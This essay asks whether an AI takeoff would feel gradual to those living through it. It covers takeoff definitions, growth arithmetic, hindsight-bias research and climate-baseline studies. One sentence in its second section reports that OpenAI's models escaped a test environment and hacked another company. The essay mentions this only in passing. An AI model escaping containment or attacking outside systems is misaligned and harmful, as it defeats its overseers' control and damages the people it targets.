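# Why transformative change may feel gradual to those living through it

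## What it means for change to feel gradual

In writing about artificial intelligence, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world become very large. Most people who discuss takeoff put it in the future, but Sam Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that it had already started, and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". His reason was partly that technological progress follows an exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is smooth throughout. He asked readers to compare how the prospect of something close to human-level general AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years had actually been like.

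Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Predicting a gentle takeoff is convenient for the head of an AI company because it reassures customers and gives governments less reason to intervene. His argument therefore needs checking, though his interest in it doesn't make it wrong. His later statements are harder to reconcile with it. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, he said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer follow or control it.) By December he was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and calling for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, as reported by Sanders (2026) in *Sam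 Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Within eighteen months, he had described the event as begun, then as present, then as about to happen. Perhaps he meant something different each time. As Sanders points out, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, and without one even an insider has little more than impressions for judging when it happens.

### Measured, felt and remembered speed

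Altman's claim conflates three kinds of speed that often differ. Measured speed is how much a quantity changes in a given time. Felt speed is how quickly things seem to be moving to the people living through the change. Remembered speed is how quickly people later believe things moved. Altman starts from the shape of a curve, which describes measured speed, and ends with a prediction about felt speed, but his evidence, a look back to 2020, concerns remembered speed.

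Economic growth can feel slow even when it is fast by historical standards. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1 per cent for the year, a figure that ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) called "sluggish". Maddison's *The World Economy* estimates that world output grew by 0.3 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820. Growth ten times as fast as that strikes people as slow because they compare it with the late twentieth century. Two people can also react differently to the same curve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that a graph combining more than 40 tests of AI ability gives him vertigo because he knows something of what lies underneath, while others see a bunch of lines going up.

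Altman's essay illustrates how the speed of change people feel can differ from the speed they remember. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon they are wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. Someone asked about this years later may forget the amazement and recall only that chatbots arrived and people used them. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once it is known, also tends to make past change seem less surprising. Memory can also make a period seem more dramatic than it felt at the time. Altman predicted in December 2026 that people looking back in 20 or 30 years "will not believe how bad we have it", in which case they would remember lives that feel normal today as miserable.

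Measured growth during the Industrial Revolution was slower than the popular memory of a "revolution" suggests. DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* puts growth in world output per head at roughly 1 per cent a year in the nineteenth century. At that rate, output per head doubles in about 70 years, a long human life. But the rate between 1500 and 1800 was perhaps 0.15 per cent, so growth had sped up more than sixfold. Whether popular memory exaggerates the change therefore depends on whether one means the level of output or its rate of growth.

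### Fast, continuous, gradual

Discussions of takeoff often treat "slow", "continuous" and "gradual" as the same word. They describe different properties.

Fast and slow describe how much calendar time a change takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out his scale.

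A change is continuous if it follows the trend that came before it, however fast that trend is. A discontinuity is a jump that achieves at once what the earlier trend would have taken many years to achieve. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a machine's efficiency has been improving by 1 per cent a year and a new design adds 10 per cent overnight, that is a discontinuity of about ten years, though hardly anyone outside the trade will notice it. A quantity that has always doubled every year, and continues to do so, rises 32-fold in five years without any discontinuity.

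Here, a change is gradual for someone if each step looks small compared with the baseline that person uses.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines fast and discontinuous take-off separately, and notes that a take-off can be fast while staying in line with previous trends. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which you still would not want to ski down. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Spread evenly, that is a little over two percentage points of the economy's work every month. This pace need not break any trend, but it is hard to believe that it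 would feel gradual to the people doing the work.

A trend can also be continuous on one measure and abrupt on another. In a nuclear pile, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off can rise smoothly, but the reaction dies away when that number is just below one and grows when it is just above. The meaning of a claim about takeoff speed therefore depends on what is being measured. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) insists that the term refers to the rate at which the AI systems' intelligence changes, not to the changes people perceive in the world. Many writers use it for the effects instead, which may come long after the change in intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey whose median date for machines that outperform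 people at every task was 2047, while its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates look late today, but the 69-year gap shows that respondents expected a long delay between an ability and its use.

### How fast a "slow" takeoff would be

The best-known attempt to define the terms uses economic output. In February 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. "Complete" means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise any takeoff would count as slow, because output also doubles over the four years that end with a doubling year, provided the economy was not shrinking beforehand.

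Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, because 1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2. The table compares that rate with historical growth, using averages from Maddison and the best single year since 1961 from Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth*. The doubling times follow from the growth rates.

| World output | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
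|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 231 |
| 1820–1950 | 1.6% | 44 |
| 1950–1998 | 3.9% | 18 |
| Best single year since 1961 | 6.6% | 11 |
| Four-year doubling ("slow" takeoff) | 19% | 4 |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 |

In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Four years in a row as good as the best since 1961 would raise it by only 29 per cent. The "slow" case is therefore several times faster than anything on record for the world as a whole, and it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Its ratio between successive doubling times does fit the historical pattern. AI Impacts checked whether past doublings of world output had always followed an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long, and found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC and both based on sparse records.

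The term "slow takeoff" has misled people. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term because its writer long thought it meant a takeoff that lasts longer, while Christiano used it to mean a smoother one. The writer suspects that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, arrive sooner, because useful AI along the way would speed up further development.

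### Steady growth seen from inside

If a quantity doubles every year and its level today is 1, it was 1/32 five years ago, or about 3 per cent, and will be 32 in five years. It grew by a little less than 1 over the last five years and will grow by 31 over the next five, so on a graph with a linear scale the past looks almost flat and the future almost vertical. This is Altman's picture, and it is correct as arithmetic.

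An exponential curve looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on it. If the level at time *t* is 2 to the power *t*, then the level *h* years later is always 2 to the power *h* times as high, whatever *t* is. Someone standing on the curve ten years earlier, at less than a thousandth of today's level, would have had the same view. The view therefore cannot show where on the curve one is or whether a takeoff has started. Someone who compares each year's level with the last finds that it has doubled, as it did the year before, so growth never seems to speed up.

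People can see the steep rise ahead only if they extrapolate. In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), Tim Urban describes a person standing on a graph of progress over time who can't see what is to the right. Without a forecast, that person sees only the flat part of the curve.

Altman's geometric argument assumes that people judge change by ratios. If they judge by amounts, steady doubling does not feel steady, because each year adds twice as much as the year before and as much as all earlier years combined. Suppose a firm's software can do 1 per cent of the staff's tasks one year, 2 per cent the next, and 4 per cent the year after. Those early doublings would attract little attention. The doubling from 32 to 64 per cent also takes twelve months, but everyone at the firm would notice it. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect change to feel gradual while the quantity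 is small compared with what people care about, and much less reason afterwards.

### When the growth rate itself rises

A yearly comparison reveals acceleration only if the rate of growth is rising. The standard example is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next takes two and the next one, and mathematically the quantity becomes infinite after eight years, though in practice something would stop it before then. The yearly increases over the first seven years are 14, 17, 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100 per cent, so someone who compares each year with the last sees a higher number every time. The curve is still smooth, so *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* classifies such trends as "continuous, but fast" and reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth. This example even meets Christiano's test for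 a slow takeoff, since a four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

Acceleration can also appear in one measure while another stays steady. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the worry that AI might hardly register in world output until just before it transforms everything. A reply there, apparently Christiano's, answers with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, total output is the sum of AI and human output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant at 100, the model gives the following results.

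| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of total on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

An engineer who tracks AI output sees it triple every year, with no acceleration, while a statistician who tracks the whole economy sees growth start at an unremarkable 2.4 per cent and total output almost double within four years. Both are describing the same events correctly. A little growth in the human part of the economy would complete the doubling and make this a "slow" takeoff. The model is crude, and the reply itself lists reasons why real growth would be slower, such as people and AI still needing each other's work, and some reasons why it might be faster.

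The world economy's growth rate has risen, but too slowly for a yearly comparison to have shown it. Growth went from 0.3 to 1.6 per cent between Maddison's first two periods, a change of 1.3 percentage points across generations. In single years since 1961, it has ranged from −2.8 to 6.6 per cent, according to Trading Economics. With yearly swings that large, people need a long record to detect a slow acceleration, and in 1820 nobody had one for the world economy. When people living through a change said it felt gradual, growth may have been steady, its rise may have been lost in the yearly swings, or the quantity that was growing may still have been too small to matter to them. Telling these apart in a particular case requires knowing who noticed the change, when, and against what baseline.

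## Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

When Altman asked readers to compare the past five years with how they would have sounded in 2020, he was asking them to reconstruct what they would have thought before knowing the outcome. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since 1975, when Baruch Fischhoff published experiments from his doctoral research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003), examines how knowing what happened ("outcome knowledge") affects people's sense of how likely it was beforehand.

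### One war with four endings

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. He chose an event that few of them would know. The passage was consistent with several outcomes. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders knew how to fight on plains, suffered from the heat and cold, and became cautious only after several defeats. Students assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, or a stalemate with one.

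One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with an added sentence stating how the war had ended, and each group read a different ending. Britain had won, so three of the endings were false. Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57.2 per cent. False endings also raised the probability students gave to the stated outcome. For example, students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent among those who read no ending.

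Fischhoff repeated the design with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. He used the war and the riot twice each, with different students, for a total of six runs. Each run had four possible outcomes, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read no outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

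The British victory, the example people tend to remember, had the largest rise of the 24, at 23.4 points. Fischhoff printed full figures for four of the six runs, and the rises in those average 13.5 points. The overall average was 10.8, so the rises in the other two runs must have averaged only a little over 5. The effect was consistent in direction, but its size varied a great deal, even among students at two Israeli universities.

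Percentage points understate the change for unlikely outcomes, so Fischhoff also compared odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of a British victory rose from 0.51 (33.8/66.2) to 1.34 (57.2/42.8), a factor of 2.6. Across the 24 comparisons, the odds rose by a factor of 1.96 on average, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5. The factor tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

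Only 2.1 per cent of the students gave the reported ending a probability of 100 per cent. Fischhoff named the effect "creeping determinism" to distinguish it from the philosophical belief that whatever happens has to happen. His students still thought that things could have gone differently, but they considered the alternatives less likely.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. In the Hebrew-speaking run, the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.8 among those who had read of a British victory, 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory, and 4.3 among those given no ending. To someone who knows that the British won, this looks like the moment when their army learned how to fight in the mountains. Some of the other shifts are harder to explain. The difficulty of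 finding the enemy, which would seem to favour the Gurkhas, scored 5.7 with a British victory and only 3.7 with a Gurkha one. Each group had about 16 students, so some of this is probably noise, but the ending had a statistically significant effect on the ratings in all six runs. The same process can make a warning sign look clear only after the event.

### Trying to set the outcome aside

None of this proves that the students made a mistake, because an outcome is evidence. Fischhoff himself gave the example of a judge who knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then learns that they also won a fifth. The judge should now think a Gurkha victory more likely than before. If the students in Experiment 1 reasoned this way, they were right to learn from the outcome.

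In Experiment 2, eighty students in a statistics class read all four stories, each with an ending, and Fischhoff told them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. Learning from the endings couldn't justify higher estimates here, because students who followed the instruction would give the same answers as people who had read no ending. In 13 of 16 cases, though, they gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the students without an ending did. The average excess was 9.2 points, not significantly below the 10.8 of Experiment 1, in which Fischhoff hadn't asked students to ignore the ending.

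In Experiment 3, another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Some of the 94 had read an ending and some had not. In 14 of 16 cases, those who had read an ending thought the other students had given it a higher probability than those who had not read it did, by 8.7 points on average. They assumed that people who did not know the ending had judged its likelihood much as they themselves did after reading it.

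The table gives the figures for the Gurkha war in all three experiments. The first number in each cell is the average among students who read no ending, and the second is the average among those who read that this outcome happened.

| Outcome | Experiment 1: own estimate | Experiment 2: ignoring the ending | Experiment 3: guessing others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 → 57.2 | 29.4 → 29.8 | 26.4 → 39.4 |
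| Gurkha victory | 21.3 → 38.4 | 23.5 → 21.7 | 24.5 → 42.6 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 → 48.0 | 34.7 → 31.9 | 29.5 → 26.6 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3 → 27.0 | 12.4 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 26.2 |

The middle column doesn't fit the theory well. In Experiment 2, the effect for the war averages about one point, against nearly twelve for the other three stories. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error. He may have been right, but the design also had a weakness. Experiment 2 had no group of its own that wasn't told an ending, so he compared its students with groups from Experiment 1, and any difference between the classes would affect the result. Experiment 3 is the better test because it had its own comparison group.

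Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that people immediately absorb an outcome into what they know about a situation, without noticing, and so keep no separate memory of what they thought before. He also suggested that people who know the outcome may reason backwards from it, just as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees the wrong turns.

### Remembered predictions about Nixon's trips

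The students in these experiments had never made their own predictions about the Gurkhas. Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, therefore asked people to predict the outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972, and later to remember those predictions. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) describes the study.

Before each trip, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The researchers didn't tell them there would be a second round. Between two weeks and about six months after the trips, they asked the same students to recall their original probabilities or, if they had forgotten them, to give the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.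 The analysis used these beliefs rather than press reports because the students often disagreed with the press and with each other.

About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 per cent generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hardly better than chance. The share who generally overstated their predictions for events they believed had happened was 67 per cent among students who answered two weeks after predicting and 84 per cent among those who answered after three to six months. The bias may grow as memory fades, but the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the groups came from different classes.

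Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered values. For events that a student believed had happened, the remembered probability was about 54 plus 0.37 times the original one. For the others, it was about 7 plus 0.63 times the original. So a student who had given an event 20 per cent typically remembered giving it about 61 per cent if it seemed to have happened and about 20 per cent if it didn't. The 61 is a rough figure, because few unlikely events came true and some points on these lines are based on five answers or fewer, but the gap between the two lines is large.

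The students had in fact had many surprises. By their own later account, 10 per cent of the events they had given no chance happened, as did 16 per cent of those they had given a 5 per cent chance. But according to the predictions they remembered making, almost nothing they had thought unlikely came true.

This study is more relevant than the Gurkha passage to how people remember technological change, because the events were real and in the news, and each person's memory could be compared with what they had written down. Its main weakness is that only 53 per cent of the students were in class for the second round. The researchers posted questionnaires to absent students who had left an address, but only some replied. The results also combine students who forgot their answers and reconstructed them with students who misremembered them. This hardly matters for Altman's question, because a reader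 in 2025 who wrote nothing down in 2020 can only reconstruct what they thought then.

### Scientific results that seem obvious afterwards

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff applied the question to scientific research, where people often respond to a new finding by saying that they could have predicted it. They described experiments to their participants and asked how probable the possible results were. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes one of these, in which researchers inject a female rat with blood from a mother rat to see whether she will behave like a mother. Participants who had been told a supposed result thought it more probable than participants who had not, and also thought a repeat of the experiment more likely to produce it. Knowing one result thus affected their predictions about the future too, by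 making the phenomenon itself seem more dependable.

Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reused the four scenarios from 1977 with 90 participants from psychology courses at Heidelberg. In one scenario, scientists treat a hurricane with a chemical, and it grows either stronger or weaker. Participants who did not know the result put its probability at 49.8 per cent on average. Those who knew it, and had been told to disregard it, put it at 58.9 per cent. All of them had read an explanation of hindsight bias before they started.

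In the new part of the study, people who had answered with the result in front of them saw the same scenario without it and answered again. Their average fell to 49.2 per cent, almost exactly the figure for people who had never known the result. This is hard to reconcile with Fischhoff's idea that an outcome merges with everything else a person knows and can't be taken out again. Salmen and colleagues think that people treat a result printed on the page as something the experimenter wants them to use. A less interesting possibility is that the participants, who had just read that estimates made in hindsight tend to be too high, may have lowered their answers without recovering any earlier state of mind. The 64 who came back two weeks later all knew the result by then, and their last answer predicted their new one better than knowledge of the result did.

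Warning people about hindsight bias does little on its own to reduce it. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) recommend having people explain how a different outcome could have come about. In one study they describe, doctors who had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though they still showed some. Asking for two or three alternatives works best, because people who struggle to think of a tenth take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

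### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias. The first is memory distortion, as when a student who gave the meeting between Nixon and Mao a 40 per cent chance later recalls having said 70. The second is an impression of inevitability, as when she thinks the meeting had to happen, given the politics of the time. The third is an impression of foreseeability, as when she feels that she personally knew it would happen. The Nixon study measured memory distortion, and the Gurkha experiment came closest to measuring inevitability. Researchers usually measure foreseeability by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "I knew how the situation would turn out".

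The three forms have different causes. Distorted memory seems to be partly a side effect of ordinary learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up 2023 work by Groß and others, in which people's memories of their old estimates drifted towards the truth even when they had learned only about other items of the same kind. The sense that an outcome was inevitable depends on having a good causal story. The sense that it was foreseeable depends more on how people want to see themselves. After a failure they could have prevented, people tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders to an election or a match tend to say they knew all along.

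People can judge an outcome less foreseeable once they know it, the reverse of hindsight bias. Groß and Bayen describe an experiment by Nestler and others in which people suffered a fictitious loss after buying a risky stock. The participants rated the loss as less foreseeable in hindsight than in foresight. The three forms of hindsight bias are independent and can occur alone or together, so a person could sincerely say "I never saw that coming" and still misremember having half expected it.

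Surprise may be another reason why the bias sometimes weakens or reverses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Negative Outcomes Spur the Depressed to Say 'I Saw It Coming'* mentions earlier research in which highly surprising outcomes produced little hindsight bias. That seems to contradict Fischhoff's finding that being told an ending had happened raised its estimated odds more when the ending was less likely. Roese and Vohs reconcile the two by proposing that a surprising outcome can strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation for it. If they don't, they stay surprised and remember that they did not expect it. The passage about the Gurkhas supplied facts for explaining any of the four endings, and the relevance ratings suggest that students used them.

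If this is right, how people remember a technical breakthrough depends partly on how easily they can explain it afterwards. An AI system that they can explain as a larger version of the last one should come to seem expected fairly quickly, however much it astonished them at first. They may continue to remember a system as a shock if nobody can explain it. None of these studies tested this on a technology.

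### Replications since 2021

The original groups were small, often fewer than twenty people, so later replications matter. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2 with 890 participants and found the bias, with an effect size of *d* = 0.60. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means that an average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73 per cent of those who don't. Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's paper with 608 participants and found *d* = 0.40.

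FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists two later failed attempts to replicate the 1975 paper, one by Pinto from 2024 and one by Seda and others from 2025. That makes the tally two failures to one success, which is misleading because the failures may not be independent. Both examined depressive symptoms as a side question and report the main result in almost the same words, so they may well come from one project.

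The better documented of the two is by Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, who preregistered their plan and repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between answers given with and without the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was *d* = 0.12, which means that the average person who knew the outcome gave a higher probability than only about 55 per cent of those who didn't. Their abstract gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. There may be a misprint, because the interval excludes zero despite the finding of no difference, and 0.12 is oddly close to its lower end. Even so, the upper end is well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found. If Seda and colleagues split their sample over five groups, as Fischhoff did in Experiment 1, each had about 86 people, which is enough to detect an effect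 of 0.60 nearly every time but would usually miss one of 0.12. The bias in Brazil was therefore probably small or absent.

Beyond these three replications, Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias by 2012, in fields from medicine to football. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about experts. The one from 1991 found that expertise was associated with less bias, while the one from 2004, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that later researchers found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. He is not a neutral judge of his own discovery, and the review covers studies he especially likes, so it can't be used to count successes and failures.

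Hartmut Blank, one of the leading researchers on hindsight bias, has become more doubtful about how general it is. In 2007, Blank, Musch and Pohl called it "ubiquitous" in *Hindsight Bias*. In 2026, Blank and other colleagues surveyed 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences, as Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. They tested whether scientists who had registered their predictions in advance were less inclined to see their results as expected. They found almost no correlation (−0.01) and concluded that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is. The survey is only indirect evidence for this, because it did not compare what scientists expected beforehand with what they said afterwards. The result could also mean that scientists have the bias and registration doesn't reduce it.

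Chen and colleagues had about twice as many participants as Seda and colleagues. The Nixon study used a quite different method and found the effect in people's memories of their own predictions. The bias seems real but moderate on average, and it hardly appears in some groups or with some stories. The jump from 34 to 57 per cent is a poor guide to new cases.

### How likely and how fast

All of these experiments measured how likely an outcome seemed. Nobody asked the students in Jerusalem whether the war in Nepal had moved quickly, or whether Nixon's visit to China had felt sudden. Most of the outcomes also came as a single piece of news, such as one sentence at the end of a passage, whereas someone who lives through the spread of a technology over ten years doesn't learn the outcome all at once.

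Hindsight bias can therefore explain why an AI advance that surprised people in 2022 might seem, a few years later, like something they had expected. It does not show that the advance felt gradual in 2022. Someone who was astonished by it and someone who barely noticed it may both say today that it was always going to happen, so only a record made at the time could show how each of them reacted.

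The studies in this research that come closest to addressing timing are described by Blank and colleagues. People watched a blurred picture become sharp, and once they knew what it showed, they believed they had recognised it much earlier than they had. Other researchers found the same with anagrams, where people misjudged when the solution had become obvious. If memory treats slow changes the same way, people will think they became aware of a new technology earlier than they did. But someone who makes that mistake could still have felt the change as either slow or sudden. These laboratory findings also may not apply to an economy that changes over decades.

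## Two tests of noticing change as it happens

Fischhoff's students judged events that were already over. Researchers have used two methods to test whether people notice a change while it is happening. Psychologists showed people records of a warming climate and asked how much had changed. Data scientists and historians checked whether the messages American diplomats treated as important in the 1970s were the ones historians later singled out.

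### A frozen lake and a thermometer

*Informing the Boiling Frog* traces the climate study to Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. The town has been spared the floods, fires and droughts that make climate change obvious elsewhere, but Grace Liu, then an undergraduate there, noticed that the lake had not frozen over for several years in a row. She talked to long-term residents, searched local newspaper archives, and found that skating on the lake had declined sharply over a century and that people missed it. She and her colleagues wondered whether a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze, makes a slow change easier to see than a record of temperatures does.

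Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. Half saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a chart of whether the lake froze each winter over the same period. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the average rating was 7.5 for the freeze chart and 6.6 for the temperature chart. Liu and colleagues report an effect of *d* = 0.40 from 799 participants, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. At that size, the average person who saw the freeze chart gave a higher rating than about 66 per cent of those who saw the temperature chart.

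The comparison is fair only if both charts contain the same trend. The researchers generated the two sets of data with matched correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how consistently one thing rises or falls as another rises, in this case presumably as the years pass. For the lake, a winter with ice can count as 1 and a winter without ice as 0. Matching the correlations makes the two trends equally regular but not equally large, because a steady rise of half a degree and a steady rise of five degrees can have the same correlation. Lost freezes and degrees have no common unit, so no design could match the amounts completely. A participant might reasonably think that losing skating harms a town more than somewhat milder winters do.

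People who saw the freeze chart also thought the temperature itself had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures. A reasoned view about the value of skating does not easily explain that answer. However, the freeze-chart group had to guess the temperature change, while the other group could read it off the chart.

The team repeated the experiment with real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere that are at risk of losing their ice. The averages among the 235 participants were 7.8 and 6.7, so the effect does not depend on invented data.

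Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people see a sudden break in yes-or-no data even when the underlying trend is gradual. They asked another group of about 400 people whether they noticed the pattern change at some point, and in which year. Of those with the freeze chart, 73 per cent saw such a point, and they tended to agree on the year. Of those with the temperature chart, 56 per cent saw one, even though the rise was gradual. In both groups, people who saw a break rated the impact higher. That fits the explanation, but people who already thought the impact was large may have been more ready to report a break. The researchers also mention that a frozen lake may stir more feeling than a temperature, and that a yes-or-no chart is easier to read.

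They call the break an "illusion", which may be too strong for some real lakes. Suppose the average winter temperature rises steadily from −4 °C to 0 °C over 80 years, individual winters vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the lake freezes in any winter colder than −2 °C.

| Year | Average winter | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 °C | 98% |
| 20 | −3 °C | 84% |
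| 40 | −2 °C | 50% |
| 60 | −1 °C | 16% |
| 80 | 0 °C | 2% |

The temperature rises by one degree every twenty years. The chance of ice falls by 14 percentage points in the first twenty years and by 34 in each of the next two twenty-year periods. A skater who remembers the ice disappearing in the middle of the period would be right, but would be wrong to conclude that the climate warmed faster then. People can make the same mistake about any ability they count as present or absent. A program that fails an exam for years and then passes it may have been improving at the same pace throughout.

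Reading a chart is also a poor substitute for living somewhere, because participants saw eighty winters at once, while residents experience one a year and forget most of them. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* comes closer to ordinary experience because it surveyed people about weather they had lived through. It also concerns a yes-or-no event, since a day either breaks the record or doesn't. Across 1,605 responses, it links each extra record day to a rise of 0.008 points, on a five-point scale, in how severe people thought the daytime heat of 2022 had been compared with earlier years. Ten such days would raise the rating by less than a tenth of a point. The estimate for hurricanes, which hot days should not affect, is 0.006. That estimate is not statistically significant, but it is close enough to the heat figure to leave some doubt about how specific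 the effect is to heat. Yes-or-no events may well stand out in real life too, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence from the lake experiments.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

How unusual a winter seems to people depends on which past winters they compare it with. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated this baseline from tweets. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and identified those containing words about the weather. For each county and week of the year, they used the 1981–1990 average temperature as a fixed reference. They then tested whether people commented less on a departure from that average in places that had already had several years of similar departures.

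In cold weeks, temperatures well below the old reference drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after more than five years in a row. The pattern implied that people were judging the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Hot weather seemed to become unremarkable even faster, but that result is less certain because it comes only from very humid weeks. When Moore and colleagues included drier weeks, the effect shrank and the margins of error became large.

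People still minded the weather after they had stopped mentioning it. Moore and colleagues measured mood in tweets that contained no weather words and found that unusual heat and cold still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years. If people had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners, their mood should have recovered.

Tweets measure what people find worth saying, which isn't quite the same as what they notice. Someone who has remarked on five warm Februaries may notice that the sixth is warm too but have nothing new to say. The difference may not matter much for public debate, since a change that nobody mentions is unlikely to become a political issue.

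In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this effect "shifting baseline syndrome". He wrote that each generation of researchers takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and so underestimates the long decline. Pauly described a baseline that moves from one generation to the next, whereas the baseline in Moore and colleagues' Twitter data moves within a few years in the same population.

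Both research teams call this failure to react the "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog in slowly heated water will sit still until it cooks. Modern biologists reject this story. In *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) warmed young bullfrogs by about 0.3 °C a minute in a dry metal container with a lid they could easily move, and only some severely dehydrated frogs failed to leave. A few German experiments in the 1870s, which used slower heating, did report frogs that stayed in the water. The story also fits people badly, because the frog in it doesn't feel the heat, whereas the Twitter users apparently still felt it but stopped remarking on it.

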